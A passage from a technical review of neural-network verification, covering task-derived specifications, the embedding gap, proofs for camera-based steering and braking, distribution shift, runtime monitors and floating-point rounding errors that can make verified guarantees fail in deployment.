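### More varied training data

Another reply is to train on more varied data, so that the network can't rely on accidental regularities such as the number of bright pixels. Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the digits during training before applying the worst pixel changes they could find. The networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits. They were also harder to make robust at large ε, which is desirable because such robustness requires wrong answers. But the networks trained against large pixel changes still agreed with people less often than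 an ordinary network did.

This method also leaves the specification unchanged. A certificate at ε = 0.4 would have the same flaw for a network trained on varied data, although fewer images would probably be certified.

### Specifications from physics or the task

A more promising reply is to derive the specification from the task instead of from similarity between images. This works best when the inputs are physical quantities, as in the properties of the collision-avoidance networks and the safe control rules behind VerSAILLE. For images, another approach is to replace the cube with a set of realistic changes, such as changes in lighting.

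Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, give an example that can be checked by hand. A car drives along a straight road 6 meters wide in a crosswind. Its position sensor is off by at most 0.25 meters, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step. At each step, a neural network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, both measured from the center of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. The specification is that, whenever both readings are within 3.25 meters of the center,

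−1.25 < output + 2x − y < 1.25.

Without a correction, and with a steady wind, the car would move as far in the next step as it did in the last, to about 2x − y. The network's output must cancel this to within 1.25 meters. The wind can add 1 meter, and the sensor errors can add 2 × 0.25 meters through x and 0.25 meters through y. The total is less than 3 meters, so the car stays on the road. Daggitt and colleagues proved the same result for any number of steps in Agda, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs.

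This specification is correct because it follows from the goal, although it still depends on the limits on wind and sensor error. A specification in physical units can also be wrong, as property 2 of the collision-avoidance networks was. But someone who knows about aircraft can read it and object, whereas it's hard to tell from the number 0.4 that a 1 can turn into a 7.

### The embedding gap

Even a correct specification has to be translated before a verifier can check it. In the car, software converts each reading of r meters to (r + 4)/8 before passing it to the network, so the range from −3.25 to 3.25 meters becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. The verifier works only with these converted numbers.

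Suppose the software in the car used (r + 5)/10 instead. An input of 0.825 would then mean 3.25 meters from the center, but the person who wrote the query would take it to mean 2.6 meters. Even if the verifier proved every property in the query, the car could still leave the road.

Daggitt and colleagues call the lack of a practical method for connecting the two descriptions the embedding gap. They divide a complete proof into three steps:

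1. The network meets a condition on its numerical inputs and outputs.
2. This condition implies one in terms that people understand, such as meters.
3. That condition implies that the whole system is safe.

Verifiers handle step 1, and proof checkers such as Agda are well suited to step 3. For the digit classifier, step 1 succeeded but step 2 failed, because a label that is constant within the cube is not necessarily the label a person would give.

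Their tool, Vehicle, automates step 2 for problems like the car. The engineer writes the condition once, in meters, together with the conversion formula. Vehicle translates this into a training objective, queries for the verifier Marabou, and a statement for Agda. It also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the Agda proof fails if someone retrains the network without verifying it again. Daggitt and colleagues have proved that the translations for training and verification are correct, but not yet the translation to Agda. They describe the car as a toy scenario and acknowledge that the method isn't easily applied to computer vision or language, which lack clear criteria for correctness.

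The gap can also make a specification too strict. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an input that encodes "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. Checking the two values separately is exact, but the number of combinations grows quickly with many such inputs, so engineers usually have the verifier check the whole range from 0 to 1. A proof over that range is still valid for 0 and 1, but the verifier may report a counterexample at 0.97, which is neither "yes" nor "no".

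### What a query language can express

Most verifiers take queries written in a language called VNN-LIB. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, specifying local robustness for a single image takes a couple of thousand lines. The writer must also negate the condition by hand, because the verifier searches for a violation. To prove that the network classifies every input in the cube as a 3, one has the verifier search the cube for an input on which another digit scores at least as high. Mistakes in such a file are easy to make and hard to spot.

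Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB also had no formal definition, and developers of different verifiers implemented incompatible variants. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give the language an exact grammar and meaning, which they checked in Agda. An engineer can now specify the number format a query assumes and refer to several networks in one query. Each query now has an exact mathematical meaning, but that may not be what the engineer intended.

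The new version still builds every condition from arithmetic and comparisons on the numbers in a network's inputs, outputs and hidden layers. It can express "no pixel changes by more than 0.4", but no one knows a formula for "a person would still read this as a 3". An engineer could use a second network in place of the person and require both networks to give the same answer, but then someone would have to show that the second network gives the same answers as people.

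## Camera-based steering: which images a guarantee covers

The car in the crosswind received two position readings, so an engineer could state its input set in meters. A network that steers from camera images receives thousands of pixel values, and no simple formula describes the images it will receive in fog or at night. A cube of pixel changes wide enough to include a night scene would also include images that no camera could record. Researchers have therefore looked for input sets that contain realistic changes and little else.

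### A dial from clear weather to fog

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, describe a disturbance with a single number. They use CARLA, a driving simulator, to render two images from exactly the same camera position, one in clear weather and one in fog, at night or with a low sun. They then blend the two:

x(s) = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image), for s between 0 and 1.

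At s = 0 the road is clear, and at s = 1 the disturbance is at full strength. The highway networks take images of 7,056 numbers each, but the verifier handles only one unknown, s.

The study covers four networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs. For each of two roads, a highway loop and an urban arterial, one network was trained only on clear images and the other on clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The networks only steer, and a separate controller keeps the car at 20 mph.

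The specification comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 meters wide and the car 2.16 meters, which leaves 0.67 meters on each side. In a simple model of the car's motion, a steering error of 0.84 degrees takes the car to the edge of the lane in 1.85 seconds. The 1.85 seconds was fitted to when cars began to leave the lane on the highway. Brief errors in opposite directions cancel, so Ghalan and colleagues average the change in steering over a whole lap, at positions about 14 meters apart, and require the average to stay within 0.84 degrees. They first used the change on the worst single image instead of the average, but that rejected networks that drove well.

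### Why the interval is never too narrow

The verifier uses CROWN, the method on which α,β-CROWN is built. CROWN relaxes each ReLU to the region between two straight lines, one above its graph and one below. A relaxation keeps every output the network can produce and may add others, so the resulting interval for the steering output always contains the true range but may be wider.

Suppose the change in steering is s − 2·ReLU(s − 0.5). It rises from 0 at s = 0 to 0.5 at s = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at s = 1, so tests at the two ends would find no change. If the lower line for the ReLU is 0, the change is at most s, which gives an upper bound of 1 over the whole range, twice the true maximum. If the range is split at 0.5, the ReLU is off in the first half and on in the second, so neither half needs an approximation and the bound becomes exactly 0.5.

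Ghalan and colleagues cut each range into 16 pieces. With only four, one of the bounds came out 7% above the tolerance.

They also let the strength vary from one position to the next. The arterial has 133 positions, so trying ten strengths at each would mean testing 10¹³³ combinations. But each position contributes its own term to the average, so the largest possible average is the average of each position's largest term. The proof therefore covers every combination with 133 × 16 = 2,128 small calculations. These take a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving one condition in the simulator.

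### Proofs compared with laps

Each network also drove three laps in each condition. The table omits clear weather, where the proof is trivial because the change in steering is zero by definition.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | stayed in lane, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Highway, mixed-trained | stayed in lane, proved | stayed in lane, proved | stayed in lane, proved |
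| Arterial, clear-trained | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Arterial, mixed-trained | stayed in lane, not proved | stayed in lane, not proved | stayed in lane, proved |

The proofs and the laps agree in ten of twelve cases. The six highway cases are weaker evidence than the arterial ones because the tolerance was fitted to highway laps, although the highway verdicts would stay the same even if the tolerance changed considerably.

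The two cases that disagree are not verifier errors. Ghalan and colleagues found strengths that vary by position and raise the average error to about 1.2 times the tolerance. These are real counterexamples in the input set, but no simulated lap could include them because the simulator applies one strength to the whole road.

The clear-trained arterial network would have passed a check at full strength alone, where its average error was 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun. The error was largest at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerance in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times in low sun at s = 0.60. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the network failed at strengths between the test cases.

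The proof found something that endpoint tests would have missed, but it doesn't explain why the car left its lane. That happened at full strength, where the calculated error was well within the tolerance. The verdict "not proved" was therefore right for the wrong reason, and the lap average is an unreliable stand-in for staying in the lane. One reason may be that a long error to the left on one stretch can cancel a long error to the right on another. The captured images also show the road from fixed positions, whereas the camera on a car that has drifted views it from elsewhere. The one arterial case with a proof also suggests that the average is unreliable. In that case, in low sun, the mixed-trained network came 2.19 feet from the center of the lane, which is the entire allowance, while at night, without a proof, it stayed within 1.00 foot.

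It is also unclear whether the blends look like real weather. In the standard formula for fog, the light that reaches the camera from an object falls exponentially with distance. Fog of half the density then resembles a blend with s near 0.5 for close objects and near 1 for distant ones, so no single s reproduces it. Ghalan and colleagues had tried this formula in place of rendered fog and dropped it. The formula matched the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog. The blends may have a similar problem, and driving at intermediate strengths remains future work.

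Ghalan and colleagues state that such evidence can be part of a safety case but cannot replace one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Their safety case would also need evidence about braking, other traffic, real cameras and rain. They left out rain because the simulator renders it with a random element.

### Letting a second network draw the images

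A blend needs two matching images of every scene. A generative model, a network that produces images, can instead learn a type of change from examples. It takes either an original image or the vehicle's position, along with a few numbers called latent variables that control things like the amount of fog. Connecting its output directly to the input of the network under test creates one larger network, and a verifier can bound the final output over a range of latent variables.

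This greatly reduces the number of inputs, which strongly affects how much computation exact methods need. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind with up to 68 million parameters and only five inputs: the distance to a vehicle ahead and four latent variables.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022), an early study of the method, trained generators to add fog, blur and other changes to small images. The verifier was tested on 100 photographs that a CIFAR-10 classifier labeled correctly. It proved that the label survives fog for 84 of them when the latent variables could vary by up to 0.1, for 64 at 0.2, and for 11 at 0.5. Some of the other photographs may also be robust, because each proof had a limit of 20 minutes. The proofs also showed that classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in how many images can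 be certified. Two digit classifiers each read about 79% of artificially slanted digits correctly, but the verifier certified 37% of the images it tried for one and 74% for the other.

The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that people inspect each counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. Inspection helps when the generator produces impossible images, but if it has never learned to produce dense fog, the proof may succeed without yielding a counterexample to inspect.

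Researchers disagree about whether the generator should have latent variables. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, argue that ordinary latent variables are random noise without physical meaning. Nobody knows what range to allow for them, so engineers choose a wide one, and the verifier has to consider many images the camera would never record. Their generator produces exactly one image for each state of the vehicle and is trained to produce images that lead the controller to the right action. The resulting bounds were 1.9 to 69 times narrower. However, one image per state means one kind of lighting, so the guarantee does not cover a change in the weather.

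*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) calculates images from explicit geometric transformations instead of using a learned generator. This works for changes that geometry can describe.

### Emergency braking under a moving sun

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latent variables but gives them physical meaning. Its test case is a car that must stop before reaching an obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and another uses the estimate and the speed to set the brakes, 20 times a second. The generator for color images has one latent variable, the sun's altitude, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees. A proof therefore covers a range of conditions that a person can name. The proof also allows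 the sun to jump between frames, which makes the task harder than necessary but does not weaken the result.

The researchers divided all combinations of starting distance up to 60 meters and speed up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells and tried to prove for each cell that the car always stops in time.

| Generator | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale, noise as latent variables, earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
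| Grayscale, noise as latent variables, new verifier | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Color, sun's altitude as latent variable, new verifier | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the collisions are physically unavoidable. Full braking slows this car by 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 meters to stop from 30 m/s. No controller could stop in time from roughly 32% of the starting states. The verifier had not yet analyzed 1,822 of the undecided cells for color images.

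The color results use a simpler distance network than the original benchmark does. The original network is more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 meters instead of 0.38, but in ten GPU-hours the verifier proved only 10 cells for it, compared with 120 for the simpler one. An engineer who needs a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

All these guarantees apply to generated images. The color generator's images resemble new simulator frames much more closely than those of an older generator with 130 times as many parameters. However, Akinwande and colleagues note that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces.

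### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those assumed in training or verification. A proof over X covers every input in X, common or rare, so it still holds after any shift that stays inside X. For example, if the weather changes from mostly clear to mostly foggy, the probability of failure stays at zero as long as every image is still in X.

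If some inputs fall outside X, every failure must come from among them, so

probability of failure ≤ probability that the input is outside X.

This holds for any distribution, provided that the specification, the plant model, the deployed network and the verifier are all sound. Suppose 0.1% of frames fall outside X. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 frames an hour, of which about 108 have no guarantee. The network may handle all of them correctly. But they could occur consecutively, for example in a fog bank, and would then last 3.6 seconds.

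The inequality lets us estimate how often the network's inputs leave a known set instead of how often the network fails. This is easier in one respect, because we don't have to know the right output for each frame. But it still requires representative data from actual use, and successive video frames are far from independent samples.

For the camera studies above, practically every real frame lies outside X, so the inequality's upper bound on the probability of failure is close to 1. The steering guarantee covers only 133 line segments for each condition on the arterial, in a space with thousands of dimensions. A little sensor noise, or a camera position between two of the captured ones, puts an image outside all of them. The braking generator has the same problem, because distance, speed and sun altitude can vary its images in at most three independent directions. A useful guarantee would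 have to cover all images within some distance of the generated ones, and someone would have to show that real images are that close.

### Small shifts of the whole distribution

Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, take another approach, which allows every input to move a little. They measure a shift by the smallest average distance that the inputs would have to move to turn the old distribution into the new one. Call this distance ρ. Their bound is

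average loss on new data ≤ average loss on old data + ρ × L,

where the loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong an output is. With an old average of 0.02, a ρ of 0.01 and an L of 5, the new average would be at most 0.07.

The bound has two conditions:

- **Covariate shift within a known distance.** Only the mix of inputs changes, by at most ρ. The right answer for any given input stays the same.
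- **Certified sensitivity.** A verifier has proved a limit on how fast the network's output can change, and L combines this limit with the sensitivity of the loss.

Their counterexample violates the first condition. On the old data, the right answer is always 0 and the network always outputs 0. The inputs then shift by an arbitrarily small amount and every right answer becomes 1, so the network is always wrong. Proving a limit on the network's sensitivity would not have helped, because its output never changes. The second condition matters too, because if a network's output jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, moving every input slightly past that point can turn every correct answer into a wrong one.

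But the two conditions are not quite enough, because the proof compares the losses at two inputs as if both had the same right answer. Suppose the right answer is 0 for x up to 0.5 and 1 above it, and the network always outputs 0, so L is 0. The network is wrong half the time when inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but 56% of the time when they are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1, even though both conditions hold and the bound is 50%.

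The bound holds if the correct answer for each input stays the same when the input changes. Fog roughly meets this condition because it doesn't change where the road goes, but switching from the highway to the arterial does not, because the curves are different. Even when the bound holds, it limits only the average loss, and it becomes useless once ρ × L reaches 1.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

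If a guarantee covers only a certain set of inputs, the system should detect when an input falls outside that set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues similarly that a system should detect when it leaves its operating domain, the conditions under which it is designed and permitted to work. Aviation regulators also use this concept. The paper points out that an input can lie inside the operating domain and still be unlike anything in the training data. The verified input set may differ from both the operating domain and the training data.

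A run-time monitor is software that checks inputs or outputs during operation and rejects suspicious ones. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. The second checks whether four properties of the image, such as brightness, are within the range seen in training. The third looks for unusual values inside the network.

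The test used 2,212 synthetic images. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them by a strict standard for the runway's position. All figures except those in the last column are percentages of all images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Approach path | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
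| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the network was right about them. Rejecting images at random would leave the error rate (last column) at 20.2%, and the three monitors together only reduced it to 17.7%. The check of image properties did hardly better than random rejection.

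That check worked much better on images that the researchers had deliberately degraded. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images, and the check caught nearly all of these errors. But it rejected about 95% of the images, most of which the network had read correctly. Under medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the check missed most of these errors (32.7% of all images). Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject so many good images are not yet ready for safety-critical systems.

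None of these monitors tests whether an image belongs to a verified input set. Such a test takes a few comparisons for the collision-avoidance networks, because their set consists of ranges for distance, angle and speed. For generated images, software would have to search for a state and latent variables that reproduce the current frame closely enough. Physical latent variables make part of this search easier. For example, a car can calculate the sun's altitude from its clock and location, although it can't detect a dirty lens this way.

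## The network as it runs on hardware: rounding, order of operations and software

A deployed network can violate a proven specification even on an input inside the verified set, because the computer doesn't evaluate exactly the formula that the verifier analyzed. Most proofs treat weights, inputs and sums as real numbers. The deployed network stores them as floating-point numbers with a fixed number of binary digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the implementation gap.

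Verifiers use real arithmetic mainly to keep the problem manageable, because a ReLU network then has a limited number of linear pieces. Rounding turns every addition into a step function with tiny steps, and a solver that modeled each step would have far more pieces to handle. According to *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), both α,β-CROWN and Marabou, which several of the earlier cases relied on, assume real arithmetic for the network and for their own calculations.

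### Why the order of a sum matters

The 64-bit floating-point format keeps 53 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) exactly, but it can't store 2⁵³ + 1. The computer rounds that sum back down to 2⁵³, so adding 1 has no effect. This makes the order of a sum important:

- (1 + 2⁵³) − 2⁵³ = 0
- 1 + (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) = 1

Unlike addition in ordinary algebra, floating-point addition isn't associative, so regrouping the terms can change the total. Most networks use 32-bit numbers, which keep 24 binary digits. Adding 1 to 2²⁴, or about 17 million, therefore gives 2²⁴ again, and adding another 1 still doesn't change it, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2²⁴ + 2. Trained networks rarely add numbers of such different sizes, and their rounding errors are usually tiny, but each neuron may add hundreds of products and pass its error on to the next layer.

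A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, computes them in parallel, and combines the results. If it combines them as they arrive, the order depends on which part finishes first and can change from run to run. Cordeiro and colleagues list other causes, such as software that automatically picks the fastest algorithm for the current workload or merges neighboring layers to save time. ONNX, the file format in which most verifiers receive a network, doesn't specify the order of operations.

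Language models' results apparently vary mainly because servers process requests in batches, not because of timing. This explanation comes from an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025). The batch size changes with demand, and the arithmetic changes with the batch size, so the same request can get a different answer when the server is busy.

### A set of possible outputs

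If the order can vary, the deployed network has a set of possible outputs for each input, containing the result of every way the hardware and software might carry out the calculation. A guarantee about the deployed network has to cover the whole set. There are three ways to add the numbers 1, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³, and the third, (1 − 2⁵³) + 2⁵³, gives 1. The set of possible outputs is {0, 1}, while the real-number answer is 1.

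Some verifiers account for rounding with outward-rounded interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting bounds also hold for the deployed network if the verifier performs the same operations in the same order and number format, because rounding a result to the nearest available number never gives less than rounding it down or more than rounding it up. For (1 + 2⁵³) − 2⁵³, the verifier bounds the first sum between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the total between 0 and 2. This interval contains both the deployed output, 0, and the exact answer, 1.

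But suppose the verifier computes 1 + (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) instead. It never has to round, so it reports an output of exactly 1. That is correct in real arithmetic, but a machine that adds in the first order outputs 0, so the verifier is wrong about the deployed network. A difference in number format can have the same effect, because bounds calculated with 64-bit numbers may be too narrow for a network that runs with 32-bit numbers.

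Checking every order of addition separately is infeasible, because ten numbers can be added in 34,459,425 ways and a typical layer adds far more than ten for each neuron. A single bound can cover every order, but it must allow for the worst rounding error at every step, so it is looser than an interval for one known order.

Researchers have also deliberately built networks that behave differently once deployed, and they reported that these networks mislead every sound verifier they knew of.

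### Errors in the network and errors in the solver

Earlier work had found two related problems. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, studied differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran each with five standard implementations of its convolutional layers, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. They darkened test images until the complete verifier MIPVerify could only just prove them robust, then looked for a permitted change that made the running network classify the image differently.

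They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, and in those cases the proofs did not hold for the network as it ran. The number of successes varied considerably between implementations, and one fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

These images were deliberately borderline. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, which has looser bounds, on the digits. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but for none of the darkened ones. The looser bounds happened to provide a safety margin, but such a margin isn't guaranteed to always be large enough.

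Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, found that rounding errors inside the verifier MIPVerify can make its results wrong. They built a small network with a deliberate counterexample. For every version of the simple design they tried, MIPVerify reported that no counterexample existed, with each of three optimization solvers. The network computed its formula correctly when it ran, and the rounding error happened in the solver. Outward rounding in the verifier can prevent this problem, but it doesn't help when the deployed network performs its operations in a different order from the one the verifier assumed.

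### How much this matters for an ordinary network

Murray's experiments suggest that the danger is small for untampered networks that use 32-bit numbers. Murray tested a certifier that has a formal proof of correctness and computes in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. For three image classifiers, Murray found pairs of images that broke its certificates, but the images in each pair were only 0.00000004 to 0.000002 apart in straight-line distance. The limits normally used for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3, at least 70,000 times larger. At those limits, a search of the certified test images found no false certificates.

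Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors much larger. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but 24 of those certificates were now false at the normal limit. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. These are minimum figures, because the search may have missed some false certificates. A certifier that assumes real arithmetic ignores rounding errors, so it can't use them to distinguish the altered networks from the originals.

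If a network comes from a trusted source, rounding is probably a smaller worry than a wrong specification or plant model. In the power-grid study, an error of one part in a million would change the 997.8 MW violation by about a kilowatt. Rounding matters more when a tiny difference can change a decision. For example, if a collision-avoidance network gives two advisories nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which way the aircraft turns.

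Rounding also matters for specifications that leave no margin for error. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), a common replacement for S-shaped "sigmoid" functions that take more computation. In real arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x increases. With 32-bit numbers, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 takes the denominator past 16, where the available numbers are twice as far apart, and the computer rounds it up enough to lower the result. A correct proof that the formula never decreases therefore doesn't hold for the program that computes it.

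Lower precision makes the problem worse. When Murray ran the three classifiers with 16-bit numbers, the image pairs that broke certificates were up to 0.009 apart, which is no longer negligible next to a limit of 0.141. Many specialized chips use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers to save time and power.

Rounding can also mean that a counterexample no longer violates the specification. Manino and colleagues translated networks from a verifier competition into C, a programming language common in embedded systems, and reran the known counterexamples. For two of 208 problems, none of the counterexamples violated the specification in C. Competition judges therefore need a rule for borderline cases.

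### Proving a margin larger than the rounding error

The most direct remedy is to prove that the specification holds by some margin and that rounding error can't eliminate that margin. Jia and Rinard give an example of a margin chosen without such a proof: verifying a network for pixel changes of up to 0.1 and then claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. Without a bound on the rounding error, nobody knows whether that difference is large enough.

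Murray derives such a bound. With 32-bit numbers, each operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. A sum of n products then differs from its exact value by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) × (sum of the products' absolute values),

apart from a minute allowance for numbers very close to zero. For 784 products, the first factor is about 0.000047. If the absolute values add up to 20, the error is at most about 0.001. The formula holds for every order of addition. It can be pessimistic, however. For the three numbers 1, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic, it gives a bound of about 6, although the actual error is at most 1.

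The method carries these errors through the network layer by layer and checks that no number becomes too large for the format. It then combines them with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the margin between two scores can change. Suppose that:

- the deployed network scores the right label 2.00 higher than its nearest rival;
- rounding accounts for at most 0.01 of this margin at the original image;
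- the permitted change is 0.3 and the Lipschitz constant is 5, so the exact margin can fall by at most 1.50;
- rounding can change the margin by at most 0.02 at any other permitted image.

The deployed margin is then at least 2.00 − 0.01 − 1.50 − 0.02 = 0.47, so the label can't change. If the original margin were 1.52, a check that assumed real arithmetic would pass the image with 0.02 to spare, but Murray's check would reject it because rounding could reduce the margin by up to 0.03.

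Rounding appears twice because a Lipschitz constant applies only to the exact formula. The deployed network's output changes in small jumps, so its slope has no maximum. We therefore convert from the deployed output to the exact one at the original image, and convert back at the altered image.

The drawback is that the method certifies fewer inputs. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for six networks. In the last column, measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network replace some of the worst-case assumptions.

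| Task | Assuming real arithmetic | With rounding bound | With bound and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

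CIFAR-10 loses the most because its images are large relative to the permitted change. The bound on rounding errors grows with the size of the numbers in the image, while the margin needed in real arithmetic grows with the permitted change. Measured in the same way, the CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as large as the permitted change, compared with 35 times for the 62-class characters. The network doesn't explain the difference, since the character network has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point.

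The check takes milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a preparatory calculation of a few minutes at most. An older verifier, GPUPoly, tracks rounding at each step of its analysis and loses far more of its certifications. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that it certified and the network classified correctly fell from 41.3% to 3.0% once it allowed for 32-bit rounding, even though Murray left out some of the rounding errors. For Murray's method with measurements, the share fell from 36.0% to 27.5%. With 16-bit numbers, neither method certified anything.

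Murray's guarantee still depends on software details. It assumes that each operation rounds in the standard way, and it doesn't yet cover merged operations or specialized accelerators. Murray avoided running the networks in TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because it replaces extremely small numbers with zero. The main theory has a computer-checked proof, but that proof doesn't cover the Python program that applies the theory.

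### Integers, a fixed order, or the program itself

Another remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of equal steps. Adding whole numbers gives the same answer in any order, as long as no total exceeds the format's range. This condition is easy to meet because a 32-bit total can hold more than 100,000 products of 8-bit numbers.

Rounding the weights to fixed steps produces a different network. In steps of 1/64, for example, a weight of 0.33 becomes 21/64, or about 0.328. Changes like this can reduce accuracy. The rounded network also needs its own proof, because a proof about the original weights doesn't apply to the new ones. That proof must also model how the network rounds results between layers. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifying integer networks requires different methods from those in mainstream verifiers. For some networks whose weights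 and activations take only two values, verification reduces to a logic problem like the 3SAT problem in the first section.

Engineers can also keep floating-point numbers and fix the order of operations. Thinking Machines Lab published code that does this for language models by making the arithmetic independent of the batch size. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the machine learning libraries PyTorch and Keras offer ways to fix which algorithm runs, but the standard software for running ONNX files doesn't. Engineers who fix the order can no longer pick the fastest method for each workload. Rounding errors remain, but each input has only one possible output. Interval arithmetic in the same order and format can then bound that output soundly.

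The most thorough approach would be to verify the program itself. Software verifiers already analyze C programs with floating-point numbers, so in principle they can prove that a network's code meets its specification. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes per problem, the verifiers on average gave the right answer on 11% of the problems and a wrong answer on 3%. They averaged 42% right on single layers, but 3% and 0% on the two groups of networks taken from the verifier competition, which have only 64 to 512 neurons.

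Most of the wrong answers were false alarms, but one verifier declared ten unsafe programs safe. ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, was the most reliable, solving 162 problems without a mistake. Its 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and its 2026 version solved 114 with no errors. This approach is therefore not ready for networks of practical size. Even a successful proof about C code would depend on the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, preserving its arithmetic.

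### Changes before and after the proof

Other software can also keep a proof from applying to the system in use. The highway steering networks take only small images, so a program in a real car would have to shrink each camera frame first. If an update changes how that program averages neighboring pixels, the network may receive images outside the verified set, even though the network and its proof haven't changed. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 6% difference in accuracy between platforms when the comparison includes the whole image pipeline, from camera noise to image processing. Manino and colleagues recall that a conversion error in conventional software destroyed a $370 million rocket.

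Engineers often compress a network before installing it, either by removing weights or by storing them with fewer digits. They can verify the resulting new function from scratch or use what Murray calls differential verification, which proves a limit on how far its outputs differ from the original's. If the original network's score exceeds the threshold in its specification by 0.3 and compression changes the score by at most 0.1, the compressed network's score exceeds the threshold by at least 0.2. The existing methods Murray describes assume real arithmetic for both networks, so the margin must also allow for rounding error.

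Even the "lossless" compression mentioned in the power-grid section preserves outputs only in exact real arithmetic, because merging neurons changes which numbers the computer adds and therefore the rounding errors.

Later updates raise the same problem. Vehicle's fingerprint of the network file changes when someone retrains the network, but not when someone installs a new graphics processor or a library update selects a different convolution algorithm. A safety case therefore has to record the number format, software versions and hardware along with the weights, and someone has to decide which changes require a new proof. A rounding bound that covers every order of addition stays valid when only the order changes. New weights require a new check. Murray's method takes milliseconds per image after the preparatory calculation, whereas checking one of the collision-avoidance properties took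 50 hours.

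## The 2026 verification competition: what the tools can decide and how often they are wrong

That 50-hour proof dates from 2017. At the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, three verifiers each settled all 186 standard problems about the collision-avoidance networks, including the one from 2017, with at most 116 seconds per problem. The competition's results show which networks the tools can handle, and give some evidence on the last condition behind every guarantee, that the verifier made no error.

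### Rules and scoring

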